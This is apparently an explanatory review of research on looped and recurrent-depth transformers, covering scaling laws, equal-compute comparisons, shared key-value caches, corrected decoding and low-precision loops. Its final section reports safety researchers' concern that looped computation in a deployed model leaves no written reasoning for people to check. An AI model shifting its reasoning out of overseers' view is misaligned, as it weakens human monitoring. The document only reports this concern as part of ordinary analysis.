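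Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also compared their Attractor Model with a plain DEQ at 60 million parameters. The DEQ started its solver from zero, took 14.6 iterations on average and reached a perplexity of 42.2. Using the same matrix for input and output words lowered its perplexity to 38.7. The Attractor Model reached 34.1 in 8.4 iterations. The comparison did not include an ordinary transformer, so it shows an improvement only over other equilibrium models.

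### Equal compute

Prairie and colleagues also asked how to spend a fixed amount of training compute. They kept the number of parameters at 140 or 370 million and varied the average number of loops. More loops per token meant fewer tokens of training text. The lowest loss came at an intermediate number of loops, and this best number rose in proportion to about the 0.40 power of the budget, while the best amount of text rose as the 0.78 power. With ten times the compute, one should therefore use about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as much text. (The two factors multiply to more than ten because the loop repeats only a third of the layers.)

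They fit the loss with the formula

loss = E + X × N⁻ˣ + Y × D⁻ʸ,

where N is the number of parameters the model would have if every loop had its own weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The formula predicted the loss of models left out of the fit to within 1.3%. At inference, an extra term shrinks exponentially with T/μ, where T is the number of loops run and μ is the average number in training. A model trained with 12 loops therefore needs 12 at inference to get as close to its best loss as a model trained with 6 gets in 6. Its best loss is lower, but every answer costs more.

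The fixed-depth baseline is the same Parcae model with a single loop, trained on more text. The looped models always have lower validation loss, but their Core scores are mixed.

| Size | Training operations (×10¹⁸) | Best number of loops | Core with looping | Core without looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | 1 | 2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 140M | 2 | 2 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| 140M | 4 | 4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 140M | 8 | 6 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
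| 140M | 16 | 8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| 140M | 64 | 10 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370M | 32 | 4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 370M | 64 | 6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 370M | 128 | 6 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

The unlooped model often scores higher at small compute budgets, while the looped model scores one or two points higher at the largest. The drop from 11.2 to 10.5 when the budget doubles suggests that scores fluctuate by about a point. The trend still makes sense, because a small model gains less and less from more text, so looping eventually becomes a better use of the extra compute. But someone with that much compute would usually train a larger model, which this experiment rules out by fixing the number of parameters.

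Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran that missing test in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*. Their looped models have one layer before the loop, two in it and one after it, so five loops make 12 layer applications with four layers' weights. They compare this with a four-layer stack, which has the same number of parameters, and a 12-layer stack, which needs about the same compute but has three times as many parameters. GSM8K is the set of school maths problems from the previous section. The perplexities come from a different text and tokenizer, so they can't be compared with Parcae's.

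| Size of looped model | Model | Training operations (×10¹⁹) | Perplexity | Average of seven tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 4-layer stack | 3.3 | 6.57 | 39.5% | 2.0% |
| 100M | Looped | 7.3 | 5.67 | 41.7% | 1.6% |
| 100M | 12-layer stack | 7.2 | 4.99 | 43.9% | 1.9% |
| 400M | 4-layer stack | 37 | 4.68 | 44.1% | 2.4% |
| 400M | Looped | 92 | 3.93 | 49.1% | 15.6% |
| 400M | 12-layer stack | 90 | 3.60 | 51.7% | 16.2% |
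| 1.6B | 4-layer stack | 465 | 3.66 | 51.1% | 7.2% |
| 1.6B | Looped | 1,273 | 3.07 | 60.0% | 47.9% |
| 1.6B | 12-layer stack | 1,233 | 2.89 | 61.5% | 48.8% |

At equal compute, the fixed-depth stack has better perplexity and a better test average than the looped model at all three sizes, but the gap narrows as the models grow. The looped model's perplexity is 13.6% higher at the smallest size and 6.3% higher at the largest, where the two are within a point on GSM8K. The looped model thus gets most of the benefit of the extra depth with a third of the weights.

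The large lead over the four-layer stack deserves less weight because few designers would spread 1.6 billion parameters over only four layers. A narrower stack with more layers would probably be a much stronger baseline. Equal-parameter comparisons like Parcae's, where the stack has 18 layers, are fairer in this respect, and they show smaller gains.

### When the first guess is already near the fixed point

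In an Attractor Model, an ordinary transformer makes a proposal in the same space as the final output, so the model can predict from it directly, without refinement. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad tried this on their trained models and found that refinement had become almost unnecessary. All three models came close to their final quality with no iterations and reached their best quality after one. At each size, the unrefined proposal matched or beat the Parcae model after eight loops. Parcae's quality keeps improving until about the eighth loop.

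In the Attractor Models, a transformer produces a proposal that is both the solver's starting point and an input to the refining block on every pass. The training signal passes from the settled state back to the proposal and moves it towards the state the solver would have found, so the refining block helps train the transformer that feeds it. This effect is called equilibrium internalization. In a plain DEQ the number of iterations grows during training, while in the Attractor Models it quickly fell to the minimum and stayed there.

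Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad add that implicit training discourages unstable fixed points because the exact gradient contains the factor (I − J)⁻¹, which becomes badly behaved near them. This can't explain why their language models are stable, because the one-step gradient omits that factor.

If this result holds up, running these models to convergence at inference has little benefit. Without the solver, they need no more computation than an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights, and they still score higher. All the other gains at equal parameter count require extra arithmetic at inference. Using a residual threshold could also waste time, since a solver may need several more iterations to meet its tolerance after the predictions have stopped improving.

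A model that answers without iterating is also a fixed-depth stack, so it has the same limits on what it can compute and loses any extra power the loop might have offered. On ordinary text this seems to do no harm on average, though a few tokens may still benefit from refinement. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's Sudoku models have no separate transformer to make a proposal, so the text result doesn't show whether the same holds for problems that need many steps.

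It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the fixed point. The Attractor Models used more training compute than the transformers on the same text, and using the extra compute in other ways might have helped as much. A good control would train the transformer on enough extra text to equal that compute, or train it to match a teacher that does not iterate. Movahedi and colleagues could not reproduce the Sudoku score from the same paper, so an independent run of the language experiments would also be valuable.

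### What the loops cost at inference

Passes through a looped block have to run one after another, because each pass starts from the state the previous one produced. Extra processors can speed up each pass, but they can't run two passes at once. A 12-layer block that runs three times therefore takes about as long as 36 separate layers.

Huang and colleagues timed prompt processing (prefill) on batches of eight prompts of about 8,000 tokens each. The 1.6-billion-parameter model with five loops took 1,482 milliseconds, and the four-layer stack with the same number of weights took 614. With a single loop for the prompt, the looped model took 642 milliseconds, close to the stack's time, but its test average fell to 48.0%, below the stack's 51.1%. The same happened at the two smaller sizes. This is the closest available comparison at equal latency, and it favours the stack, although the test puts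 the looped model in a state that rarely occurred in training.

#### One cache for all the loops

A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A looped model normally needs a separate set for each pass, because the keys and values change as the state changes. In a simple design with width 2,048 and 16-bit numbers, each layer application needs about 8 kilobytes of cache per token. For a text of 100,000 tokens, 24 layer applications need about 20 gigabytes and 48 need about 39. Looping saves memory on the weights but not on the cache, which can be the larger of the two for long texts.

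If the state settles, the keys and values settle as well, and the ones from the last loop can stand in for all the others. Huang and colleagues keep only these, and every loop of a new token reads them. They prove that this makes no difference in the limit if the update is a contraction. Let h be the new token's state, h∗ its fixed point, C the keys and values of the earlier tokens, and C∗ the values at which they settle. If c is the contraction factor and β limits how strongly the update responds to a change in C, then

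‖next h − h∗‖ ≤ c‖h − h∗‖ + β‖C − C∗‖.

With separate caches, C approaches C∗ with each loop, and both terms shrink toward zero. With a shared cache, C equals C∗ from the start, so the second term is zero. Both runs therefore reach the same h∗.

Trained models are not proven to be contractions, and they stop after a few loops, so the effect of sharing has to be measured. With the settings Huang and colleagues recommend, sharing cut the cache from 12 sets to 4 and raised perplexity by at most 0.85%. Sharing barely affects Huginn's GSM8K score but ruins the score of Ouro, whose state keeps drifting. It failed similarly on a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained at a fixed depth of five loops with full backpropagation, cutting the GSM8K score from 50.6% to 21.2%.

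Backpropagating through only the last few loops during training makes models tolerate sharing. When Huang and colleagues trained at a fixed depth of five loops with full backpropagation, sharing raised perplexity by 21%, and running 64 loops raised it by more than 25%. When they backpropagated through only the last two loops, the increases were at most 3% and 2%, respectively. This is probably because full backpropagation can train each loop to do something different, while truncated backpropagation can't coordinate the early loops with the late ones.

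The other change is to vary the number of loops. Huginn draws it from a fixed, broad distribution, so the model works at many depths, but much of its training happens away from the depth that matters. Huang and colleagues have the model learn the distribution. Depths at which it predicts well become more likely, and an added term in the objective keeps the distribution from narrowing too much. At 1.6 billion parameters, a model trained this way and run with the small cache had as good a test average as one trained at a fixed depth and run with the full cache. Without the added term, the GSM8K score fell from 47.9% to 36.5%.

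#### Orthogonal injection

Huang and colleagues also changed how the input enters the loop. In Parcae, the block receives Λh + q, where h is the old state, Λ shrinks it, and q is the injected input. If Λh happens to contain −0.5q, the block sees only half of the input, and if it contains +0.5q, the block sees one and a half times as much. Orthogonal injection first removes the part of Λh that points along q:

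Q Λh + q, with Q = I − qqᵀ/‖q‖².

The sum's component along q then equals q on every pass. The projection Q can't lengthen a vector, so it preserves the factor below 1 that keeps Parcae's linear part stable.

This has so far brought a small benefit, lowering perplexity by 0.3–1.4% compared with Parcae's injection. At the largest size the gain nearly vanished, with a perplexity of 3.08 against 3.09 and a test average of 59.26% against 59.22%. Scores on GSM8K and a programming test were lower than Parcae's.

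#### Faster reading of the prompt

With one shared cache, reading the prompt only needs to produce the final keys and values, so a network that needs less computation can try to predict them directly. Huang and colleagues trained a two-layer network to predict the state after five loops. The looped block runs once on this prediction to produce the cache, and the original model then generates the answer as usual. On long prompts this was 1.5–1.8 times as fast, with the largest speed-up, 1.79 times, at 1.6 billion parameters.

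The trained network lowers the test average more in larger models, by 1.0 point at 100 million parameters and 4.5 points at 1.6 billion. At the larger size, the GSM8K score fell from 47.9% to 32.9%. Stopping the original loop after two passes on the prompt took almost the same time and scored 33.1% on GSM8K, with a test average 0.6 points below the trained network's. The trained network therefore adds little over running fewer passes. Running three passes saved 29% of the time and lost 1.6 points on average.

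Settled states also save computation in reinforcement learning, where a model first generates answers and then computes gradients from them. The gradient stage can start from the saved final states instead of repeating the loops. This halved that stage's time, and the models scored about as well as those trained with full backpropagation. Generating answers still takes up most of training, so total training time fell by a much smaller fraction.

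#### Batches and their slowest member

Servers process many requests together, and a batch can't produce its next tokens until every request in it has finished looping. Suppose 99 tokens in 100 need 8 loops and the other needs 32. The average is 8.2 loops, but a batch of 64 requests has a 47% chance of including at least one token that needs 32, so it runs for about 19 loops on average. Adaptive halting would then lose much of its advantage. Using a fixed number of loops avoids the problem, and all the comparisons above do this for their looped models at inference, apart from the tests of the Attractor solver.

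All passes of a loop use the same weights, so a server could in principle batch together tokens that are on different passes and replace each one as soon as it finishes. This would need new scheduling software, and how much overhead it would add in practice is an open question.

Early stopping clearly helps when there is no such queue. *LoopCD* (2026), one of two papers with a method of that name, reports that an early exit raised Huginn's speed from 5.1 to 10.1 tokens per second. Its GSM8K score stayed about the same, at 33.7% against 33.2%.

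#### Fewer loops, with a correction

The other method of that name comes from Apple. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, use the difference between an early prediction and the final one. Let s₁ and s be the scores that the model gives to each possible next word after the first loop and the last. LoopCD picks the word using

s + ω(s − s₁),

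which continues the movement that the loops began. Suppose two words score 2.0 and 2.1 at the end and scored 1.0 and 1.6 after the first loop. The first word has risen by 1.0 and the second by 0.5. With ω = 0.5 the corrected scores are 2.5 and 2.35, so the model now picks the first word. A second version applies the same formula to the state itself, which avoids computing a second set of scores.

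The correction raised the larger Ouro Thinking model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 61.9% to 73.3% when the model ran all its loops, without further training. Halving the loops lowered the average score on seven multiple-choice tests by 0.17–1.29 points. The correction made up this loss in all six settings, and the corrected half-length runs used 22.5–48.2% fewer operations than uncorrected full-length runs.

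These savings are measured against the same looped model, and only on multiple-choice tests. For long written answers, the correction works only with a smaller ω of about 0.2 to 0.3. The correction also contributes little to Huginn's part of the saving. Huginn's average fell by only 0.17 points when it ran 16 loops instead of 32, because its predictions had nearly settled by then.

LoopCD shows that pushing past the state at the end of the loops helps, mostly on questions where the model's two leading answers are close. That state therefore does not always give the best answer the model could produce. Convergence shows that running the loop further would add nothing, but the model may still not have made the best use of what it computed on the way.

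#### Low-precision loops

Convergence may also limit the error from storing the weights with fewer bits. Suppose rounding the weights changes the block's output by at most e, and the original block is a contraction with factor c. By the same triangle inequality as before, the fixed point then moves by at most e/(1 − c), however many passes the loop makes. A few final passes with more accurate weights move the state back towards the original fixed point.

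*A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) covers 33 models, including Huginn and Ouro. Compressed models that worked at their usual depth kept working when they ran for longer, and those that failed still converged, but to the wrong state. A few final passes with 8-bit weights corrected these failures. On Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard, stopping at a trained halting signal and then running these passes scored up to 15 points higher than running a fixed number of loops, and read less than a third as much weight data from memory.

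### Looping in deployed models

Released models with published designs loop very little. Inkling 2 Mini makes three passes and GLM-5.4 makes two. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, reports that Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44.

OpenAI has published much less about GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune (2026), the technology publication The Information first reported in early September 2026 that the model uses recurrent depth. The news worried safety researchers because computation inside a loop leaves no written reasoning for people to check. Besides the assurance that this use is limited, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a more precise statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within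 a factor of two of GPT-4".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra does not mention looping or recurrent depth. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data and how the model learned to reason, but not the architecture.

The company's researchers have acknowledged some looping, and their statement puts a rough limit on its depth relative to GPT-4, whose number of layers OpenAI has never published. Any claim about which layers of Astra repeat, or how many times, is a guess. The figure of three or four loops that circulates online is one blogger's estimate from Pachocki's remark, and OpenAI has released nothing that indicates whether the state comes near a fixed point.
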